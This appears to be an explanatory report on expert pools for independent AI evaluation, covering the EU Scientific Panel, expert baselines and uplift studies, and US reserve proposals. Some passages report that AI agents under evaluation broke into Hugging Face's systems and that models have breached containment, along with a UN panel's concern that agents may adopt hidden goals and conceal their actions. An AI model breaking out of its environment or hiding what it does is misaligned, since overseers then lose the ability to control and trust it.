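# Shared and publicly funded pools of domain experts for independent AI evaluation

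## What an expert pool is and what experts do in an AI evaluation

An expert pool for AI evaluation is a standing list of qualified specialists that several organisations can call on when they test an AI model. The pool's operator recruits and checks members in advance. The members are domain experts, meaning specialists in fields other than AI, such as virologists, physicians, lawyers and chemists. The evaluator is the person or organisation that designs and runs the test and reports the result, and the developer is the company that builds the model. At present, evaluators mostly start a new search for experts for each project. The proposed pools would replace that search with a lasting supply of experts whom the developer does not choose, pay or direct.

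New laws are raising demand for these experts. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California followed in September with a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues survey these laws in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) and warn that qualified evaluators are few and that many of them are the developers' own staff or contractors. They add that evaluation teams need knowledge of the fields in which people use the models as well as technical skill.

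An engineer can ask a model ten thousand questions overnight and still not know whether the answers are good. A computer can often check the answers in programming, but in virology or contract law a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a detail that only a practitioner would catch. It may also take a practitioner to judge whether the question was worth asking.

Developers also define danger by comparing models with experts. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's report on its tests of the model), Anthropic set its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk at "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short. Judging how close a model is to that threshold probably requires help from people who have that talent.

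### The experts' tasks

Experts begin by writing questions that are hard and realistic and have a defensible answer. Candidates for this work on *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a test of professional work built by the expert-hiring company Mercor, sat a 30-to-45-minute interview. The better ones then took a paid one-to-two-hour assessment in writing questions and scoring guides. Those who passed got a contract, and Mercor dropped people who later underperformed. The group grew from 76 experts to 137 as the test expanded.

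Flawed questions still get into benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Anthropic removed four questions from its bioinformatics benchmark because they were badly worded. No expert solved another 23, though up to five tried each one, and Anthropic could not tell whether these questions were unsolvable or just very difficult. A larger or differently composed group of experts might have settled this.

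That uncertainty affects the experts' next task, setting a human baseline, which is the score that people reach on the same questions. Without a baseline, a model's score of 60% is hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, treats expert performance as often the most informative comparison. Under the standard, a developer that reports a baseline must state how many people took part, how it recruited them and what qualifications they had. For an "expert" baseline, it must also name the specific field, which matters because a biologist answering outside her subfield is closer to an educated layperson than to an expert.

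Good baselines therefore take a lot of work. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, recruited a group separate from the experts who built the test and matched each person to questions in their own subfield. Participants answered twice, the second time with background material. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental judgment of AI systems with that of human researchers, paid 24 people for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading each before they saw their task. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Several of the 24 had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which shows that a search for competent people can lead back to the developers.

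Experts also take part in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do something harmful. A chemist, for example, talks with the model for hours, follows up on promising answers and judges how much real help it gives, without an answer key. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming alongside automated tests and trials with human participants. Very few people may make these judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong critique, estimates that the human-intensive part of that later assessment may have involved fewer than ten experts, with three giving feedback on chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic asked no third party to check the conclusion.

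Experts then grade the answers that a computer cannot. They usually use a rubric, a list of separate criteria that an answer should meet. In *UpBench* (2025), a test built on real freelance jobs, freelancers from the matching trade write the rubric and then judge the work against each criterion. Seniority does not guarantee good grading. *DeepFact* (2026) paid specialists about $30 an hour, for more than 400 hours in total, to verify AI-written research reports. It deliberately hired current doctoral students after professors in its pilot audits were often less attentive to fine detail. A pool that admits members on reputation alone might therefore have enough people suited to red-teaming but too few suited to grading.

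The most demanding task is the uplift study, an experiment that measures whether a model helps novices do something harmful that they could not do with other easily available help. In trials that Anthropic describes on its red-team site, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical biological-weapons scenario. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude.

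In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it, although the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but the study still shows how much labour such an evaluation can take. Full attendance would have required nearly 24,000 hours of novices' time, and specialists were also needed to set the tasks, define success and keep the laboratory safe.

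A cheaper alternative is to give novices tests that experts have already built. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did this with 10 people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific or technical training but no substantial training in biology. Good questions can be reused this way, but computer-based tasks don't test the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

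### One test from recruitment to result

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an expert-built test was staffed. The test comes mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It has three computer-based tasks in molecular biology, each requiring both biological knowledge and programming.

For the human baseline, the team wanted people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. Candidates also needed at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python experience, and the team checked their CVs. Each person had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The team barred AI assistance and enforced the rule with screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork, then compared the submissions with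 answers from AI models.

The expert baseline took 175 person-hours and produced 12, 13 and 9 attempts at the three tasks. Software graded the attempts against criteria fixed beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20. All eight models in the study beat the median expert on all three tasks. Newer models have since replaced most of those eight.

At $200 each, those 34 attempts cost about $6,800 in fees, a small sum for a test that major developers have used on their own models. Finding people with both laboratory experience and Python skills was probably harder than paying them. Nine attempts are weak evidence of what "experts" can do, especially when some of the errors were programming mistakes rather than gaps in biology. A shared pool could help by supplying more people per task, or pairs with complementary skills. It would not fix a five-hour limit that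 may be too short, or a flat fee that rewards completing the task more than doing it well.

### Where the experts come from now

Experts reach an evaluation by one of three routes. One is that developers hire them directly, as Anthropic did for its red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, lists confirming safety claims, adding independence of method and supplementing expertise among the benefits of outside help in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It limits this to "where appropriate", and so far developers have largely decided when outside help is appropriate.

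Evaluators have small staffs, so they contract outside experts through freelance platforms, universities or personal acquaintance. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first case in which an evaluator worked inside a developer with access to its internal systems. One staff member from the evaluator METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues expect that as such work broadens, several evaluation organisations may have to combine to cover the necessary expertise.

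Public institutes employ specialists or borrow them from other parts of government. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites the TRAINS taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024 to bring together experts from several agencies for joint testing on national-security risks. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also worked with the Department of Energy to use the national laboratories for red-teaming. These arrangements are already a kind of expert pool, but it is limited to people who work for the government or at its laboratories.

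### What independence means

People call work from all three routes "independent", but they do not always mean the same thing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter definition, under which evaluators must be able to use their own judgment on methods and interpretation, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue evaluating over time. The framework distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access the test depends on.

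An evaluator's financial independence depends on whether a funder can withdraw support when it dislikes a result. Adan and colleagues therefore treat a research grant as under the evaluator's control for the length of the grant, but free computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers often commission and pay for outside evaluations of their own models.

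The need for access can compromise even an evaluator who takes no money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that because developers take part voluntarily, an assessor who wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid findings that would damage the relationship. Access can also be too narrow. When METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident in mid-2026, they could not query the model involved, according to Charnock and colleagues.

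Selection covers who does the testing and what they test. A developer may choose the evaluator but leave it free to decide what to test. Publication concerns who controls the report. Charnock and colleagues would allow developers a narrow right to redact sensitive material, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

Experts can help design an evaluation without running it or controlling its resources. In a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself. Across twelve African evaluation projects, control over design without control over resources never produced more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues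 concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, and that twelve cases show a pattern, not a statistical law.

A specialist who writes questions for a test that someone else runs, scores and publishes contributes expertise but does not control the evaluation. A pool can change who selects and pays the experts, but it cannot by itself secure access to the model or freedom to publish, which depend on the law or contract under which the developer cooperates.

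### Five choices that define a pool

Proposals that sound alike can differ in almost every practical respect, and five choices bring out the differences.

Expert pools can differ in who may use them, who funds them, and who selects the members and assigns them to tasks. A pool could serve a single regulator, several governments, or any accredited evaluator, including small ones that could never keep a virologist on staff. Funding might come from a public budget, from philanthropy, or from developers through an intermediary. A developer that influences how experts are selected or assigned has some influence over the evaluation's result.

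A conflict of interest is any tie, financial or otherwise, that could bias an expert's judgment or reasonably appear to. A pool's rules may exclude experts who have such ties, or may only require recusal, which means sitting out the affected task while staying in the pool. How much vetting experts need depends on what they will see. Testing a public model through its ordinary interface requires little, unreleased models and company secrets require more, and classified information requires a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background investigation.

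Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of a shared expert pool in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They listed six outside evaluators that were working on frontier models or preparing to, and judged that all but one of the established ones had strong ties to the developers they assessed. They feared a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient evaluator. Their consortium would assign each evaluation according to the evaluators' strengths, accredit evaluators for particular kinds of risk, and fix prices, so that none could win work by being cheaper or more lenient. If there were too few certified evaluators, the consortium would find academics with the missing skills.

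That last provision amounts to a rudimentary expert pool for emergencies. The proposal has weaknesses, which it partly acknowledges. Fixed prices might require an exemption from US competition law. The plan to hide evaluators' identities from developers might fail because the two groups know each other too well. Individual companies would not choose their own evaluators, but developers would still be members of the consortium that does.

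Four positions have emerged on how to supply experts for AI evaluations. Supporters of a public panel want a fixed, publicly named group of experts with formal powers, like the European Union's Scientific Panel. Supporters of a reserve would vet specialists in advance, leave them in their ordinary jobs and call them up when a test requires them. Supporters of a common fund would have developers pay into it and let a body that no developer controls assign and pay the evaluators. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes such a fund. Sceptics of pools would instead rely on permanent staff in public institutes, or on evaluators whom developers hire under stricter terms.

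## A standing public panel: the European Union's Scientific Panel

The European Union's 2024 AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission appointed 60 members to the panel on 1 June 2026. Only six months have passed, but some of the arguments for a panel can already be compared with what has happened.

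### The case for a named panel

A regulator that restricts a profitable model will have to defend its judgment, possibly in court, and the developer will want to know whose judgment it was. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's working rules, makes the members' names, CVs and declarations of interests public on a website. The Commission must also publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal trade secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. The non-profit Future of Life Institute, in *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), argued that published declarations let outsiders check the experts' independence.

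Members have some protection from the institution they advise. They serve two-year terms, and the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) lists the grounds for dismissal, such as losing independence, breaching professional secrecy or no longer contributing effectively. Giving an unwelcome opinion is not one of them, but the Commission decides whose term to renew.

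A named panel can also address the public directly. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The United Nations' own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published an assessment of the breach in September, and *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Governments, journalists and OpenAI could read and dispute the assessment. But no regulator backs the UN panel, and developers do not have to answer its questions.

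The EU panel is backed by a regulator, the AI Office. The panel can ask the office to seek documents from a developer, and it can issue a formal warning about a model, which the office must then evaluate.

Small countries may gain the most from the panel. The AI Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 69 Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States* reproduces, presents the panel as a way to reinforce national enforcement. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised the panel's national quotas and questioned whether countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert who was ready for this work. But if Malta can't find one such expert for the panel, it can't staff its own testing team either, which is a good reason for it to share experts with other countries.

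### Sixty seats

The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, and the Commission chose to fill every seat. At least four-fifths of the members (48 of 60) must be nationals of the European Economic Area, which is the 27 EU states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three. A country gets no seat if none of its applicants qualifies, and the Commission may depart from the minimum if following it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

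The European Commission's published list has 49 EEA nationals and 11 others. Every EU state has at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three. Of the 11 others, two each come from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

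Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people
- methods of risk assessment
- technical safeguards
- misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and the manipulation of populations
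- the use of models for hacking
- developers' own security
- risks that arise from a model's own tendencies, such as deception or escape from human control
- measuring the computing power used in training

Most members work in academia. The Commission says only that the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, in independent research or in civil society, and the rules exclude anyone an AI provider currently employs. Some members have run evaluations themselves. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, both of which test frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, also co-chairs the UN panel.

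Qualified applicants who did not get a seat went onto a reserve list, which lasts for the panel's term. The Commission can use it to replace departing members, but the regulation gives the list no other purpose, so it adds no capacity when the panel is busy. The Future of Life Institute had wanted a new call for each vacancy, because a list drawn up at the start misses people who were unavailable then. The final text lets the Commission issue a new call where necessary.

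### How the panel works

For each task, the Commission may consult the panel's chair and then appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors from among the panel's sixty members. When choosing them, it considers their expertise, availability, possible conflicts of interest and security concerns.

The rapporteur and contributors receive a fee only if the AI Office requested the task. Members may start work on a warning about a model on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no fee for that work. The Commission reimburses members' travel and, if the secretariat agrees, subsistence costs.

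National regulators can use the panel too. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI products comply with the Act, sends its request to the AI Office and explains why it needs help and why the request is proportionate. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, taking into account how busy the panel is and whether other states will still have access to experts. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. The regulation sets no deadline for the panel's answer and leaves timetables to the rules of procedure.

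Nobody has put a figure on what a member state pays for the experts' help. The original Article 69 allowed fees and left their level to the implementing regulation, which had to consider cost-effectiveness and access for all member states. The implementing regulation sets no fees. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 replaced those instructions with a simpler rule, under which a state may have to pay the same rate as the Commission pays the experts. Any fee would therefore follow the Commission's general rules on paying outside experts and be the same for every state, regardless of size. The law still leaves open whether the Commission will charge at all.

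A developer's internal documents are harder to obtain. The rapporteur needs authorisation from at least one-third of the members, or 20 on a full panel. The request must show that the rapporteur cannot do the task without the documents and is asking for no more than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it may prepare a Commission decision requesting the documents.

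Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the developer sends, and they can view it only through a secure system and for a limited time. Before they get access, the rapporteur must declare that they will use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. All members sign a confidentiality declaration and must follow EU rules on classified information, but the call for applicants did not list a security clearance as a requirement.

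The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category with extra duties for the developer. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

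An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, 31 on a full panel. The Commission's draft had first required a larger, qualified majority, which the Future of Life Institute called too strict for a warning with no automatic consequences. The AI Office must process an alert within two weeks. It can then demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to act, or close the alert.

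The rules on access and voting work poorly together. If an alert relies on a developer's confidential documents, at least 31 members have to support it, but only three may read the documents. The other 28 would be voting on their colleagues' description, and the confidentiality rules leave unclear how detailed that description could be.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model when documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. If the appointment could bias a member's current work for the panel, the Commission gives that work to someone else.

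### When a national authority suspects a model

Suppose Latvia's market surveillance authority learns that an AI assistant for farmers has given several users workable instructions for making a toxic gas. The authority's options depend on who built the assistant.

If a Latvian start-up built the product on another company's model, the national authority supervises the start-up and can ask for the panel's help. The AI Office agrees within two weeks, and the Commission appoints a rapporteur who knows chemical risks, with two contributors. They find that other products using the model give the same answers, which suggests the fault is in the model, not the start-up's product. They then want to see the model developer's own safety tests. Twenty members authorise the request, the AI Office takes up to two more weeks to approve it, and the developer needs time to reply. If the documents confirm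 the suspicion, the three draft an alert. At least 31 members vote for it, and the AI Office has another two weeks to decide what to do.

The AI Office can take up to two weeks over each of its three decisions, or six weeks in all. It can take longer if a request is incomplete, because the two weeks start only once it has the full information. The panel's analysis, the two votes and the developer's reply add to this, so a total of several months would not be surprising. That may be acceptable for a slow-moving problem such as discrimination, but it is a long delay if a model is giving people instructions for making a toxic gas.

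If the same company made both the model and the assistant, as with the best-known chatbots, the procedure is different. The July 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for most such products. The Latvian authority can ask it to investigate if there are solid reasons to suspect a violation, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office decides whether to bring in outside experts and whom to choose. The Latvian authority probably couldn't request the panel's help itself, because it would have no enforcement task of its own to support, so its access to the experts would be indirect.

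### The first six months

The European Commission opened the call for members on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Hundreds of people applied before it closed in September, according to Zenner. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

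The summer's incidents shaped the panel's early agenda. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They discussed cases in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor models, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in late November, panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices.

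Drafting questions is modest work, though specialists can make it harder for a company to give a vague answer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, the panel's first contribution to enforcement concerned events that may fall outside its powers.

The panel's work in November was mostly organisational. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the chair and vice-chair met the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, and that leaders of both bodies then joined a meeting of the AI Board, where member states sit. The panel first met in person on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, CBRN risks and loss of control, and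 could also propose their own topics.

The Commission's accounts of these meetings mention no alert, published opinion or request from a national authority. The UN panel, which has no enforcement powers, published its assessment of the Hugging Face breach 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The comparison is slightly unfair because the EU's experts were contributing to an official inquiry that limits what they can say. Still, the EU panel has so far done useful work mainly out of public view, and the powers that distinguish it from an ordinary advisory committee remain untested.

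### A larger pool that regulators seldom use

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has run a Support Pool of Experts since 2022. The pool is much larger and more loosely organized than the AI panel. It is a list of people whom regulators can hire for projects, and it has no votes or powers of its own. According to the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026), the Board had processed 897 applications and accepted 635 people by November 2025. About 71% of them were legal specialists and a quarter were technical specialists.

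By the end of 2025 the pool had produced 30 projects, of which 25 were complete. Only nine authorities had proposed a project. The published projects from 2025 generally name a single expert. If that is typical, fewer than one in twenty people on the list have worked on a project.

The projects look useful. One expert wrote a guide to the privacy risks of large language models after Croatia's regulator noticed a growing number of enquiries. Another spent about ten months studying data brokers for the Belgian regulator, using a method other countries can reuse. Others improved a tool for auditing websites and summarised 62 decisions on a disputed point of privacy law. This work is closer to commissioned research than to help with an urgent case, even though supporting investigations is one of the pool's stated purposes. The EDPB publishes the results with a disclaimer that they represent only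 their authors' views.

Demand shows some signs of growing. Three authorities used the pool again in 2025 after an earlier success, and two of the EDPB's own drafting teams used it for the first time. The Board has opened a new list that runs until 2030. But recruiting experts was not the main constraint. Use may be limited because someone inside an authority has to notice the need, define a project and supervise it, and the smallest authorities have the least time for that. Money may also be a factor. In either case, the AI panel can help small states as promised only if they have at least one official who knows what to ask.

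### Quotas, gatekeeping and testing

Zenner blames member states for the nationality rules. The implementing regulation needed their approval, and they used this to press the Commission for quotas. Zenner would have preferred to choose leading researchers regardless of nationality, especially independent evaluators and younger people with hands-on experience. The Future of Life Institute supported the rules because they ensured fair representation and prevented a few countries from dominating. It also pointed out that the minimum of one seat per country left almost half the panel open.

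The objection looks weaker now that the panel has been appointed. After giving one seat to each of the 29 EEA countries represented, the Commission had 31 seats it could fill much more freely. It appointed 11 people from outside the EEA and could have appointed 12, so that limit did not keep anyone out. Nationality is also a looser requirement than residence. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, is Irish but has long worked at Cambridge. The cap of three per country may have excluded more expertise, since seven countries reached it, but only the Commission knows whether it passed over a stronger fourth candidate from Germany or Sweden. The quotas probably did keep out some expertise, but the panel still has several of the independent evaluators Zenner wanted.

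The AI Office's control over access is a more serious problem. The office decides whether a national authority gets help, whether to pursue a request for a developer's documents, whether the experts may see them, and what happens to an alert. It also runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The Future of Life Institute asked for a public summary of the office's decision on every alert. The final regulation does not require these summaries, so the office could close an alert without telling the public why, or that the alert existed.

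This arrangement makes sense because somebody has to protect trade secrets and a part-time panel cannot enforce the law itself. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents or help, and it reports regularly to the AI Board on the document requests. But the office also needs enough staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, October 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement. The July amendment entitles the office to "adequate resources" without specifying an amount. An overstretched office could technically meet its two-week deadlines by asking for more information, since a request does not count as complete until the answer arrives. Publishing the reasons for closing alerts, with trade secrets removed, would be an easy improvement.

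The third complaint, that the panel's experts advise rather than test, is largely right. The panel helps to develop evaluation methods, but it has no laboratory or computing power of its own. Article 69 requires the Commission to coordinate the experts with separate EU facilities for testing AI. The AI Office has also treated outside evaluators as a separate matter, holding a workshop on the qualifications and independence they should have, which is described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the Act's most demanding rules still rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results.

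Article 92 partly answers the complaint by letting the Commission appoint panel members to evaluate a model, but few of them are domain experts. *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* requires every member to have expertise "in the field of AI", so a virologist who has never studied AI would not qualify, even if she were very good at judging a model's answers about viruses. At least two members, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, come from biosecurity, and they could help design a biological test or judge whether a developer's test was adequate. But a human baseline like the one for ABC-Bench needs a larger group of specialists, whom the AI Office would have to recruit from outside the panel.

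## A pre-cleared government reserve and the security vetting it needs

A reserve could supply specialists that a panel of sixty lacks. The main current proposals are American and mostly concern emergencies. Whether reservists could also help with routine testing depends partly on how much of that work requires a security clearance.

### Why keep experts in reserve

No government can predict exactly which experts it will need. If a new model is good at designing toxins, the government needs toxicologists to judge how good. Six months later, it may need experts in nuclear engineering or power grid control systems. If it employed them all permanently, it would be paying many of them to wait, and they could lose touch with the laboratories and companies where they keep their knowledge current.

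Hiring outside experts when the need arises is slow. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025) used practitioner interviews and an analysis of federal hiring law to examine how quickly the US government could bring in specialists during an AI crisis. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a security clearance can take longer. CAISI, the national laboratories and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA already have some of the expertise, but the study describes such teams as generally small and overstretched.

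Developers can release new models faster than the government grants security clearances. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that a Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 in September. A chemist who applied for a clearance in April and faced the average wait would still have been waiting in September.

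### The existing ways to bring people in

O'Brien and colleagues identify three hiring routes that suit short-term work. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, agencies can borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres. The lending institution may keep paying the salary, so a borrowed expert can cost the government nothing. For-profit companies can't take part, which the researchers consider the biggest drawback because so many AI experts work for such companies. This exclusion matters less for virologists or physicians, many of whom work in universities and non-profit hospitals.

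A more serious problem is that the lender can end the arrangement at any time. A university may agree to lend its epidemiologist in a quiet year and then want her back during an outbreak, just when the government needs her.

An agency can also appoint someone as an expert or consultant, regardless of who employs them. But the appointee cannot do work that the agency's regular employees already do, which could be a problem if CAISI wanted a chemist to grade answers alongside its own chemists. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to the usual competitive hiring rules, generally restricts the work less. But the government must pay the whole salary, and some categories allow only 30 to 60 days of service a year.

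All three routes generally allow people to work only when needed. An agency could therefore hire a specialist, obtain her clearance, issue her badge and let her return to her ordinary job on "zero-hour" status until it needs her. The paperwork would still take months, but the agency would finish it before a crisis. Agencies could build much of a reserve this way without a new law.

Contractors could work on similar terms. The government would sign a contract in advance to keep experts on call, and pay only for the hours they worked. The Federal Emergency Management Agency already signs advance contracts for goods and services it may need after a disaster. Contractors may advise, but they can't make decisions that belong to the government. An agency that hires them also needs staff competent to check their work, and would struggle to supervise a contracted biologist if it had no biologist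 of its own.

### The proposed National AI Reserve Corps

O'Brien and colleagues' most ambitious recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps. A permanent office would recruit independent researchers and people from companies, universities, research centres and non-profits. It would arrange their clearances in advance and call them up for days or weeks at a time. Members would be "special government employees", a status for people expected to serve no more than 130 days a year. Conflict-of-interest rules are somewhat looser for these employees, which would make it easier for developers' staff to join.

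Members would also train together, perhaps twice a year. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination because people from different institutions have different ideas of who is in charge. The study suggests holding exercises alongside the big AI conferences, which many members would attend anyway.

It leaves open which part of government should run the corps. The Department of Energy has scientific expertise but is not primarily an emergency service. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, understands the subject but has few resources and little experience of crises. The Department of Homeland Security has that experience, but several researchers at frontier AI companies said they would be less willing to join a programme it sponsored, because of its bureaucracy and their objections to some of its work.

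For AI evaluation, the plan has a gap in expertise. The study's list of skills to recruit covers AI safety research, red-teaming, the protection of model weights and data forensics, but not virology or medicine. The study does ask agencies to record which of their staff combine AI with biology, but a corps recruited from the skills list could still face a biological emergency with very few people who understand the virus.

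### From a digital corps to a presidential order

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Eric Schmidt chaired, proposed a civilian technology reserve called the National Reserve Digital Corps. Its members would have worked for the government at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers, on terms modelled on the military reserves. Members of Congress introduced bills for a similar corps in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law.

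The Biden administration instead hired staff, bringing in around 250 people through its AI Talent Surge between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The Trump administration then launched the Tech Force, which mainly recruits early-career technologists. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026), Mahmood asked Congress to fund the Tech Force and add a part-time Tech Force Reserve.

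On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a separate reserve, the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", to help the government with AI national security issues "as needed". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to lead the work in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security. The director must also consult the intelligence agencies and the Departments of War and Energy, among others.

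The memorandum describes who may join only as "non-governmental AI talent" and doesn't mention citizenship, clearance, length of service or ties to developers. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "top non-governmental experts". A virologist might count as an expert but not as AI talent, so the wording could matter when OPM writes the entry rules.

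OPM had 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to establish the reserve, which is much easier than having one ready by then. No launch announcement or member list has been found. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among the practical difficulties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* points out that the reserve also has no appropriation and no lasting basis in law, so the next president could drop it. The advocacy group wants Congress to charter a reserve of people who already hold clearances and fund it through the annual defence bill. That would make the reserve durable but would not by itself make it a source of independent evaluators, because the proposal, like the memorandum, is mainly about helping the government use AI and respond to crises.

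### What a clearance involves

The United States has three main levels of clearance: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence, called "sensitive compartmented information" (SCI), requires additional approval, and the Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear secrets. People with a clearance may read a particular document only if they also need it for their task.

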